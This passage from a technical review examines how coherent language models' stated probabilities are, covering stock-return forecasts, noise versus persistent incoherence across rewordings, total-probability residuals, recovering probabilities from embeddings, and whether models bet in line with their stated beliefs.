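Asking about how two stocks move together, in addition to asking about each stock separately, raised the profit by 0.0024 on average, more than the entire profit in the main experiment. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of both stocks, then asked about the 14 events for each stock and the 16 combinations of their ranges, such as stock A falling below −1 while stock B ends between 0 and 1.

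Adding events cannot lower the profit, because every earlier bet remains available. Andrews and Sarkar therefore controlled for size by comparing sets with the same number of events. Each set contained the four ranges for stock A and four combinations. In a "linked" set, the combinations joined one range of stock A with each of the four ranges of stock B, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range of A. In a "dispersed" set, each combination used a different range of A, so no such equation applied. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison with two trading days instead of two stocks, the linked sets' profit was 0.0021 higher.

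The model answered each question in a separate session, so its answer could not depend on which other events were in the set. The linked sets reveal errors that the dispersed sets leave hidden because they add an equation that the forecasts must satisfy, not because the model reasons worse about linked events. A low profit on loosely related questions is therefore only weak evidence of coherence, and comparing profits between studies that use different events makes little sense.

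The measure also works for outcomes that nobody will know for years. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast the return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are almost four times the next-day figure, but the prompts were also longer and asked the model to assume that the company would survive.

### Headlines, phone batteries and other additions

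Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompt while keeping the 14 events the same. These tests used only GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add the number of past returns in each range | Decrease |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then apply judgment | Large increase |
| Name the company | Small increase |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Large increase |
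| Ask about an event and its complement together | Decrease |
| Ask about two events that are not complements together | Increase |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Nearly zero |

The first row is consistent with miscounting causing some of the incoherence, since the model no longer has to count. The second row seems to contradict this, but those instructions also had the model adjust the counts by its own judgment, and its adjustments may have differed between sessions. A headline could have a similar effect if the model treats it as good news in one session and as nearly irrelevant in another.

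In a further test, the prompt included a note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven versions significantly increased the guaranteed profit, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Another version was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The largest increases, about tenfold, came from a note that expressed optimism about the stock and one in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

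A small influence on each answer can produce such an increase. If a note moves every probability one twentieth of the way towards 70%, 16% becomes 18.7%, and the probabilities of the four ranges sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.035 = 1.09. Selling all four in equal amounts then guarantees a profit of 0.09 / 4, or 0.0225, about eleven times the original average. Andrews and Sarkar report the profits but not the direction in which the answers moved, so a pull towards 70% is only one possible explanation. Such a pull also cannot explain the effect of the coffee, which involves no number.

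Other research suggests that the strength of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to influence an estimate, depends on the model and the answer format. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), models estimated factual quantities after seeing a high or low number from a random generator. When GPT-OSS-120B gave a single estimate, the shift was 3.9% of the distance between the two numbers on a logarithmic scale, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. When it gave five weighted estimates, the shift was 19.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the same change reduced the shift from 94.6% to 33.8%.

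*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with low confidence are susceptible to anchors even when they are accurate. Tomorrow's stock return is very uncertain, so irrelevant notes may affect forecasts of it more than they affect answers to questions the model finds easy.

### All the events in one query

When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 events at once, the remaining incoherence was about as small as rounding alone would produce. This is probably because the model could assign probabilities to the four ranges and add them up to get the other ten. Asking about pairs of events that were not complements increased the guaranteed profit, so asking more than one question at once is not enough to reduce incoherence.

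Jhang found a smaller effect in four other set-ups, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models estimated the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", either separately or together. Asking for all four together lowered the probability of "A and B" relative to that of B, its less likely part, by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Jhang notes that this design cannot show whether the models responded to the visible logical relation or just to having the other values in the same reply. Typed-decision models may not benefit at all, since asking Jev ten questions in one request did not change its incoherence.

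More coherent answers can be worse. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave six models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places. When a model gave all the heights in one reply, the later ones depended on those it had already written. The resulting curves were more internally consistent but less faithful to the original points. A warning that the points did not determine a unique curve also affected these joint answers less. Similarly, a model that misjudges the probability of the first range of stock returns could adjust the other 13 probabilities to fit the mistake. Comparing the Brier scores of joint and separate forecasts would show whether the stock forecasts had this problem.

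Asking about related events together also does little for ordinary users, who ask about one event and do not list 13 related ones. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to consider related events even when the user asks about only one.

### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several answers to each question before calculating the profit can remove incoherence caused by random variation. Suppose the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1.02 in one round and 0.98 in the next. Each round allows a guaranteed profit of 0.01, but the averaged probabilities sum to 1 and allow none. If the probabilities sum to 1.02 in both rounds, the averages still allow a profit of 0.01.

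Averaging a model's answers over several rounds never gives a higher profit than the mean profit of the separate rounds. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging up to five answers reduced the profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five rounds, even with random sampling on. Random variation between rounds is therefore not the main cause of the model's incoherence.

This does not rule out an effect of wording, because all five rounds used the same words. The questions about complements asked for the probability that the return "does not fall" in a range. If that phrase made every answer two points too high, the average would also be two points too high. Stable answers can still be sensitive to the prompt. An irrelevant note about coffee changed the forecasts, even though repeating the question rarely did.

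Andrews proposes describing each event in several ways and counting any disagreement between the descriptions as incoherence. Dragonevskiy did something similar with first-token probabilities from four small open models, asking about each statement with a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit within a single format was 0.0001, but bets between the two formats guaranteed an average profit of 0.064. For 13.3% of the statements, the profit exceeded 0.25, meaning the two probabilities differed by more than 50 points. The profit within each format was also low partly because the model gave probabilities near 0 or 1, which easily satisfy many of the rules.

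Andrews and Sarkar caution that they tested only one subject, stock returns, and that the ranking of the 15 models might change with a different prompt. Stock returns are also unusual because the prompt supplies 60 past cases to count. GPT-OSS-120B's low profit may reflect careful counting more than coherent judgment, and the model may be much less coherent about events such as a blockade of Taiwan, which have no comparable past cases to count.

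## Repeating and paraphrasing questions to separate noise from persistent incoherence

If a model's answers vary at random, a statement and its negation will rarely sum to exactly 1, even when the model's average answers are perfectly coherent. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give the example of a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, whether the question is about the statement or its negation. Both averages are 0.5, so they sum to 1. But two single answers sum to 0.4 a quarter of the time, to 1 half of the time, and to 1.6 a quarter of the time. The average absolute gap is

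¼ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.3.

Adding more questions does not shrink this figure, because gaps above and below 1 cannot cancel when the average ignores their signs. An average gap of 0.3 is therefore evidence of incoherent judgment only if the variation from repeating and rewording the questions would produce a much smaller gap by itself.

### How large a gap noise produces

Real forecasting systems vary less than this. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.4 that forecast 50 questions from the betting site Polymarket five times each. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 0.041. For a coherent forecaster with normally distributed noise of that size, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.041, or 0.058, and would differ from 1 by 0.046 on average.

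In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of a forecaster built on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.06 on average. If the noise is symmetric, the sum of two random errors is typically as large as their difference, so even a coherent forecaster with this much noise would miss by 0.06 on average when giving two probabilities that should total 1. Jev missed by 0.064, but its noise floor was only 0.013. Noise could therefore explain a gap of about this size in the Qwen forecaster, but very little of Jev's.

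Averaging repeated answers reduces repeat noise, but slowly. In the example with answers of 0.2 and 0.8, if each question were asked 80 times, the sum of the two averages would still differ from 1 by about 0.04.

Repeating a question also cannot reveal the effect of its wording. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts rarely varied between repeats, but they changed with the wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found something similar for questions about whether an act is acceptable. With random sampling on, 40% of the repeated questions received the same answer every time, so averaging repeats could not remove the inconsistency between different forms of a question. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested how consistently models grade texts. On all four tasks, the models agreed with themselves less across two wordings of the instructions than across repeats of one wording. The agreement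 score fell by 0.034 when they judged relevance and by 0.181 when they judged coherence.

### The law of total probability with an unstated cause

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash separated noise from persistent incoherence by asking related questions in three wordings. The questions tested whether the model's answers obeyed the law of total probability. Wolf and colleagues applied this law to groups within a population, while Potash averaged over the possible states of something that was not in the prompt and that the model had to infer, weighting each state by its probability.

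One prompt concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, and each is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The prompt lists how many of each source's past reports were right. The unstated fact is whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. From the numbers in the prompt, Potash calculated a 25.8% chance that it is. The plant's chance of closing is 11.4% if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so overall it is

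0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The model answers five questions in separate conversations: how likely the plant is to close, how likely the Gazette is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each case. Potash combines the last four answers as in the calculation above. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the combined one. If the direct answer were 40% and the combined one 30.7%, the residual would be −0.405 − (−0.814), or about 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

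The questions come in four families:

| Family | What the prompt contains | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports about a claim, with each source's record | Whether a source is careful or careless |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults the machine has |
| Causal | A table of counts, such as batteries by charging speed, production line and condition | How much of an effect is due to a third factor, such as the production line |
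| HoVer | A claim split into parts, with reports about the parts | Whether the part that links the others is true, or whether a source is careful |

HoVer is an existing dataset of claims that take several steps to verify. Potash had a model replace the real names with invented ones so that the tested models could not answer from memory. In every family except the causal one, half the items state every probability and half use only words such as "usually". The correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because answers near 0 or 1 would leave little room for incoherence.

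The causal items are questions about what would happen if someone imposed a treatment. In one, 59.8% of slowly charged batteries kept most of their capacity, but technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the better production line. If every battery were charged slowly, the figure would be 52.6%.

The test matters for systems that combine many of a model's judgments. Potash's example is Scientist AI, a proposal from the organisation LawZero for a system that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. The system can reach an answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations. If the two routes disagree, the answer depends on how someone broke the question down.

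### Splitting the residual

For 57 of the items outside the causal family, Potash asked every question in three wordings: "What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". Each HoVer item allows two tests, one for each fact the model must infer, so there are 83 tests in total.

The method treats each residual as a persistent part plus noise. For test i and wording k,

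rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the same for all three wordings and the noise eᵢₖ averages zero, with a variance of σ². The variance among a test's three residuals estimates σ², since μᵢ does not vary between them. Averaging this variance over all the tests and taking the square root gives the rewording noise.

The mean of a test's three residuals still contains some noise. Because the variance of a mean of three independent errors is a third of the variance of one, the expected square of the mean is

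μᵢ² + σ²/3.

Potash therefore averages the squared means over all the tests, subtracts σ²/3, and takes the square root. Here is an invented example with two tests:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Test B | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

The rewording noise is √0.04, or 0.2. The average of the squared means is (0.09 + 0) / 2 = 0.045. Subtracting 0.04 / 3 leaves 0.032, so the persistent part is √0.032, or about 0.18. It comes entirely from test A, since the residuals of test B scatter around zero.

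The persistent part can be a bias that all tests share or an error that differs from test to test. A shared bias shows up in the average of the residuals, which is 0.15 in the example. If a model's residuals were 0.3 on half the tests and −0.3 on the other half, that average would be zero, but the persistent part would still be 0.3.

The design limits what "persistent" means here in two ways. The model answered each wording only once, so the rewording noise includes an unknown amount of repeat noise. The three wordings also differ only in how the question opens, and every conditional question used the same phrase, "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". If that phrase shifts a model's answers, the shift counts as persistent incoherence even though the wording caused it.

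### Results for seven models

All figures in this table except those in the last column are in log-odds. The mean residual is the average size of the residual across the 90 items in their first wording.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
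| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same mean residual and similar noise, but the persistent part of the residual was more than twice as large for Gemini. By these estimates, averaging over many wordings would reduce GLM's root-mean-square residual from 0.54 to 0.11, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.28.

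That contrast is uncertain, because the two models' intervals overlap and Potash reports no test of the difference between their persistent parts. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 83 tests were independent. The two tests of a HoVer item share the same direct answer, so an error in that answer affects both. Taking the square root also pushes estimates upward when the true value is near zero, so Potash counts persistent incoherence as detected only when the interval excludes zero. Because detection depends on noise as well as size, GPT-6.1 Sol meets this standard with an estimate of 0.08, while Grok 4.7, which is much noisier, does not, with an estimate of 0.21.

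DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent part is larger than its mean residual because the persistent part is a root mean square, which gives large errors more weight. Half of DeepSeek's residuals were below 0.013, but it was consistently wrong on a few items.

Most of the incoherence appeared when the model had to reason through several linked claims. When the source and diagnostic prompts stated every probability, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. Replacing the numbers with words raised the mean residual only slightly in the diagnostic family, to 0.075 for Gemini and 0.110 for Haiku. On HoVer items described in words, the two models' mean residuals reached 0.64 and 0.80, respectively.

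Potash also checked whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation, and of all the possible states, summed to 1. The median deviation from 1 was at most 0.02 for every model, even though Potash asked each question in a separate conversation. Cho and Koshiyama found no incoherence between the probabilities of success and failure when the scenario determined them. Both results suggest that current models can handle negation well when they can calculate the answer, but they don't show that models do so for open-ended forecasts.

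The persistent errors mostly differed from item to item. Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 above its combined answers on average, while Gemini's were 0.11 below. A HoVer claim is true only if all its parts are, so Haiku may overestimate conjunctions, but Gemini's average difference is in the opposite direction. A bias towards one answer word or towards 50% could explain this pattern only if it varied with the item.

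In two errors in the causal family, the model calculated precisely but gave incoherent answers because it answered a different question from the one asked. Asked what would happen if all the batteries in one item were charged slowly, DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is exactly the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity, but ignores the effect of the production line. Its answers to the separate questions about each line were all correct and combined to the right figure, 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

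### Reasoning length

The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but this is weak evidence about how reasoning affects coherence, because the models come from different companies and did not all run at the same effort setting. Within-model correlations between the amount of reasoning on an item and the size of its residual ranged from −0.22 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.25 for Haiku. Difficulty can confound these correlations, because a hard item may cause both more reasoning and a larger residual.

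Potash therefore compared the three wordings of each test, which keeps the difficulty the same. The wording that led to more reasoning was neither more nor less coherent. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and every interval included zero. Because this comparison uses only the natural variation in reasoning length between wordings, it does not show what would happen if a model did no reasoning, or ten times as much.

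### Large residuals and wrong answers

Because each item has a known correct probability, Potash could check whether incoherent answers are also less accurate. In every model, answers with larger residuals also tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most 0.1. The correlations between coherence and accuracy in forecasting compare different models, but these compare answers from the same model, so differences in general ability cannot explain them.

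Part of the relation is arithmetic. The residual is the direct answer minus the combined answer, so it also equals the error of the first minus the error of the second. It follows that

size of residual ≤ size of direct error + size of combined error.

A residual of 1 therefore means that at least one of the two answers is wrong by 0.5 or more. Even if the two errors were unrelated, the residual would be correlated with each of them because it contains both. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with equal typical size, the correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the direct error would be about 0.46. The observed correlations are close to this, so they need no further explanation, such as confusing items causing incoherence and error separately.

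The residual is still useful as a warning because anyone can compute it without knowing the truth, but it does not show which answer to trust. When the residual was above 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's tests but only 28% of Haiku's. A small residual does not guarantee accuracy either, since direct answers with residuals of at most 0.1 were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average. Some of that error comes from the items described in words, where the "correct" probability depends on the number Potash assigned to a word such as "usually".

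### Is negation worse than paraphrase?

An experimenter can compare how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation are from summing to 1 with how much a paraphrase changes them. Imel and Qi did this in a simulation of how opinions spread, using open versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with three or four billion parameters. Each simulated person sees a claim, their own current probability for it and the probabilities their peers reported, and the model then gives a new probability. In the mirrored version, the claim becomes its opposite and every probability p becomes 1 − p. For example, someone who gives "the token is red" a probability of 0.75, with peers at 0.8, becomes someone who gives "the token is blue" a probability of 0.25, with peers at 0.2. The new probabilities from the two versions should sum to 1.

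Across 24 invented situations, the gap was two to ten times as large as the change from paraphrasing, depending on the model and whether the prompt included evidence about the outcome. Many pairs were still perfectly coherent, including 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs with evidence.

Repetition did not remove the gap. Imel and Qi collected 80 answers to each question for six of the situations. For Llama with evidence, the gap was 0.184 between single answers and 0.168 between the averages. Qwen gave the same answer all 80 times. The original pairs did not contain the word "not", so it was not the main cause of the gap. Using an explicit negation instead widened the gap for Qwen and Llama but narrowed it for Gemma.

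The comparison is slightly uneven because the mirrored version changes five numbers in the prompt and the paraphrase changes none. A model could understand both claims and still fail because it reacts more strongly to high numbers than to low ones. Qwen reacted unevenly in a separate test with 48 real claims. When it initially gave a claim a low probability and peers favored the claim, its probability rose by 0.38, but in the opposite case, it fell by only 0.23. This tendency would push the total for a claim and its opposite above 1, and Qwen's totals for these claims averaged 1.19.

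Li and colleagues cite an audit of Jev that had a different result. They report that when Jev classified texts by topic, its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a total only 0.016 away from 1, and paraphrases caused changes at least as large. In their own experiment the gap was 0.064, but they had no paraphrases to compare it with. They concede that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording instead of a failure to follow the negation rule.

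Task difficulty could explain the difference between 0.016 and 0.064. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Jev missed by only 0.018 when it was confident about a label, and the topic of a text is often obvious. If most of the audit's answers were near 0 or 1, negation and paraphrase had little room to change them. Two other audits they cite found larger misses. One found an average of 0.045 on 48 judging tasks, and the other found totals between 0.71 and 1.42.

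Negation and paraphrase can cause changes of the same average size for different reasons. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Jev's totals were too high by 0.054 on average, so most of the average change of 0.064 was upward. If paraphrases raised half of the answers by 0.064 and lowered the other half by the same amount, the average size would be the same, but the changes would cancel out. A fair comparison therefore needs to measure the direction of the changes as well as their size, and to include paraphrases of the difficult items.

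### Stable answers that carry little information

Verbalized probabilities can be poor even when paraphrasing barely changes them. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ten versions of the instructions for answering a factual question, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When a model's answer kept the same meaning across versions, its stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02 on the two datasets in the main results.

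The researchers also tested whether confidence changes when it should. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the difference was only 0.03 on one dataset and 0.07 on the other, so the models gave similar confidence to conflicting answers. On the second dataset, which asks about less well-known facts, the calibration error was 0.61. The probability of "True" as the next token varied more with the instructions, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, but it also varied more with the answer's meaning, with differences of 0.18 and 0.25.

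These paraphrases did not reword the question itself, so the results do not show that stated probabilities would stay the same if the event were reworded. The GPT-5.4 forecasting system produced stable final forecasts, but the steps behind them were less stable. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* compared differently worded descriptions of the same consideration across the five runs. In 86% of cases, the model was consistent about whether the consideration made the event more or less likely.

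Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 37 additions to a basic forecasting prompt on four models from 2024. Only two changed the Brier score significantly, and both made it worse. One of these, which told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, raised the score by 0.030 and moved the forecasts further from 50%. These results do not show that wording has no effect, because a prompt that leaves the Brier score unchanged could still make some forecasts better and others worse.

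### Equivalent descriptions of a known probability

Wording can matter even when the prompt states the probability. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice about 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and law. One version of a prompt might give an "80% chance of success" and the other a "20% chance of not succeeding". The model then advised for or against the action, or answered "uncertain".

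The recommendation differed between the two descriptions in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. To compare this with the noise from repeating a question, Zhang and colleagues had three of the models answer conversational versions of 32 scenarios three times each. The recommendation changed in 34.2% of cases between the two descriptions, but in only 7.1% between repeats of the same description.

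The effect is therefore much larger than repeat noise, but it was measured on advice rather than on an elicited credence. A model could identify the two descriptions as equivalent and still give more weight to the outcome that the prompt mentions. The models' confidence in their advice, on a scale from 1 to 5, also differed by 0.70 on average between the descriptions, but confidence in a recommendation need not follow the probability of success.

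### Noise, bias and unreliable judgment

Together, repetition and paraphrase can narrow down the cause of a gap, though they cannot always identify it:

| What happens to the gap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It disappears when identical questions are repeated and averaged | Random variation between replies |
| It survives repetition but disappears when paraphrases are averaged | Stable effects of particular wordings, in different directions |
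| It survives both, with a similar size and direction for every item | A bias in the readout or a general habit of answering |
| It survives both, but its size and direction depend on the item | Related questions lead the model to judgments that do not fit together |

Incoherence that comes from noise is not necessarily harmless. Someone who asks GLM a question once gets one noisy answer, which by Potash's measures is about as incoherent as a single answer from Gemini. The difference between noise and persistent incoherence matters only to someone who can ask the question several times.

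A bias shared by all items is weak evidence of what the model has concluded about each one. Averaging over repetitions and paraphrases cannot remove it, because all of them contain it. The same is true of the pull towards 50% in Costello and Watts's theory.

Errors that persist and differ between items are the best evidence of unreliable judgment, but a bias that depends on content can also produce them. For example, if a model lowers its probabilities only for unpleasant outcomes, its errors will vary with the subject even though they all have the same cause.

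None of these experiments combines all the necessary comparisons for forecasts from current models. Imel and Qi repeated their questions in only one wording, and Potash asked each wording only once. Asking for the probabilities of 100 events and their negations, each in five paraphrases and ten times per paraphrase, would take 10,000 separate conversations. The variation among the ten repeats would measure repeat noise, and the remaining variation among the five paraphrases would measure the effect of wording. Persistent incoherence would be the amount by which the average probabilities for an event and its negation fail to sum to 1.

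## Comparing stated probabilities with internal representations and choices

Averaging over repeats and paraphrases removes noise, but it cannot show whether the remaining incoherence lies in a model's beliefs or in how it reports them. A model might represent the chance of a blockade as a single stable probability and distort it when asked, or it might have no such probability. To distinguish these cases, researchers need evidence other than stated probabilities, such as the model's internal activations or its choices. They also need an account of what would count as a model's belief.

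### Do language models have credences?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who describe a model as 75% confident in a claim mean that the model itself has that level of confidence. They reject the reading that this is shorthand for a token's probability, because scientists attribute confidence in claims about the world, not just in which word comes next. They also reject the reading that the number is only a useful, well-calibrated output, because developers say they want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model has a confidence to report. Researchers can reply that they use the numbers without assuming that the model has any confidence, but then they cannot say whether it reports its confidence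 honestly.

Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Credences could explain how a model finds its way around a simulated space described in text, but so could statistical patterns in language. Probes of a model's activations can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But the information they pick up need not be a belief, since a desire that happened to correlate with truth would allow the same predictions. It also need not come in degrees, as credences do.

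Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that current readouts measure them:

- A model draws its written number at random from several possible ones, so it is a matter of chance whether it states its real credence. This objection has less force for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, whose stock forecasts rarely changed between repeats.
- Besides the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens changes how often an answer appears. A temperature of 1 with no exclusions avoids these distortions, but no known mechanism makes the frequencies match credences.
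- The first-token ratio of "yes" to "yes" and "no" together leaves out hedged replies, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The ratio also differs between equivalent questions, so relying on one wording is arbitrary.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose defining a model's credence as this same ratio, counting every way of assenting to or dissenting from "Is it the case that p?". They exclude hedged replies because how strongly a model believes something is separate from how well its words describe that strength. Their definition does not require assent to "not p" to equal dissent from p, which allows them to reply to the objection about wording that a model for which the two differ has incoherent credences.

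This reply places the incoherence in the belief by definition, so a fixed bias against the word "yes" would count as incoherent belief even though it has nothing to do with the subject of the question. Anyone using the definition also needs a reason to prefer one readout, since Qwen3.8-27B's first-token and verbalized probabilities erred in opposite directions. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the definition fails for a model that has learned to lie.

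They argue that whether a model should be coherent depends on its training. There is no reason a model trained only to predict text should be coherent, because the text contradicts itself. Such a model may be modelling its data correctly even when it assigns a probability above 50% to both a statement and its negation. Its internal states are not beliefs, because their function is to predict text rather than to be true.

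Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new purpose. Hofweber and colleagues apply the philosopher James Joyce's 1998 theorem that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative with a better Brier score, and conclude that a model that aims at truth should be coherent. One objection, which they acknowledge, is that human raters reward what they believe to be true. Another is that developers also reward other qualities, such as being helpful or concise.

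On their account, incoherent answers are hard to interpret because a chat model has gone through both kinds of training. A contradiction may mean that the model fails to aim at truth, or that it has successfully learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which a model was trained from scratch on partly synthetic text with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities appeared to track that amount, which suggests that some incoherence comes from the data.

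### Recovering probabilities from embeddings

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for coherent probabilities inside Google's Gemma-2-9b. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and a question about the complement of each event, such as rolling a number other than 5. For each question they recorded the embedding, here the list of numbers that the model's final layer computes at the question's last token.

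They then trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses each embedding into ten numbers and reconstructs it from them. In a second training step, they flipped the sign of the first number, kept the other nine, and trained the networks to produce the embedding of the complementary question. Whatever distinguishes an event from its complement should therefore collect in the first number, z. Zhu and colleagues interpret z as the log-odds of the event, so that

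p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ),

and changing z to −z changes p to 1 − p. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the ones that Gemma stated.

These are the results on 480 new questions about other combinations of dice:

| Method | Average distance of the total from 1 | Correlation with the true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated probability | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
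| Stated probabilities, each divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip training | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The constraint does not guarantee the 0.038, because the autoencoder computes z for an event and its complement from separate embeddings, and nothing forces the two values to be opposite on new questions. They were nearly opposite, so Gemma's embeddings must contain some feature that reverses between an event and its complement.

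That feature might represent the wording of the question rather than a probability. Rolling a number other than 5 is much more likely than rolling a 5, and the same holds for most questions of this form. A feature that only detected the phrase "other than" would therefore reverse between the two questions and also correlate with the true probability. Measuring the correlation separately for each form of question would show how much of it comes from the wording.

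Results from other layers suggest that the training imposes much of the coherence. On the training questions, probabilities recovered from the final layer had totals that differed from 1 by 0.023 on average, and their correlation with the true probabilities was 0.83. In a much earlier layer, the totals differed from 1 by only 0.014, but the correlation was −0.47. The most coherent totals therefore came from a layer where z tracked the probability poorly and in the wrong direction. The direction can reverse because the constraint treats an event and its complement alike, so it does not determine which should have the higher z.

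The recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones, which does not support Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that models may lose information when they write their probabilities as text. Dividing the stated probabilities by their total removed more incoherence than recovery did, with about the same error. Asking Gemma about both events in one prompt and letting it reason worked better still, with almost no incoherence and a mean squared error of 0.07. With Llama-3.1-8b, recovery reduced the average incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07 but again did not improve accuracy.

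The linear probe's failure is not evidence that the information is missing. Gemma's embeddings have 3,584 dimensions, more than the 3,456 training questions, so the probe could fit the training answers almost perfectly without learning a general rule.

The model also may not use a number that researchers can read from its activations. This concern applies equally to the probes whose estimates changed when Dies and colleagues reversed a conjunction. Zhu and colleagues propose changing the activations along z to see whether the stated probabilities become more coherent. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the number than being able to recover it from the activations.

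### Bets against stated probabilities

Keeling and Street treat credences as real mental states that help cause behaviour. On the rival behaviourist view, a credence is a number that an observer derives from an agent's choices. Both views connect belief to action. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein set for attributing beliefs to models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use condition requires the belief to influence what the model does.

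In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this with bets. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about events on the forecasting site Metaculus and measured both first-token and verbalized probabilities. They then showed the models the market's probability and told them to bet in line with their beliefs.

Suppose a model gives an event 70% and the market gives it 60%. The model should bet on the event. If it wants to maximize its expected money, it should bet everything. If it wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which penalizes large losses more, it should bet a share of

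(0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 25%.

At most 79% of any model's bets went in the direction its probabilities favoured, and the GPT models bet the other way in most cases. Random bets would match the probabilities about half of the time, so noise alone cannot explain the GPT models' lower rate. Six of the seven models always chose the right side in a practice task with a fair coin, so inability to calculate is not the main cause.

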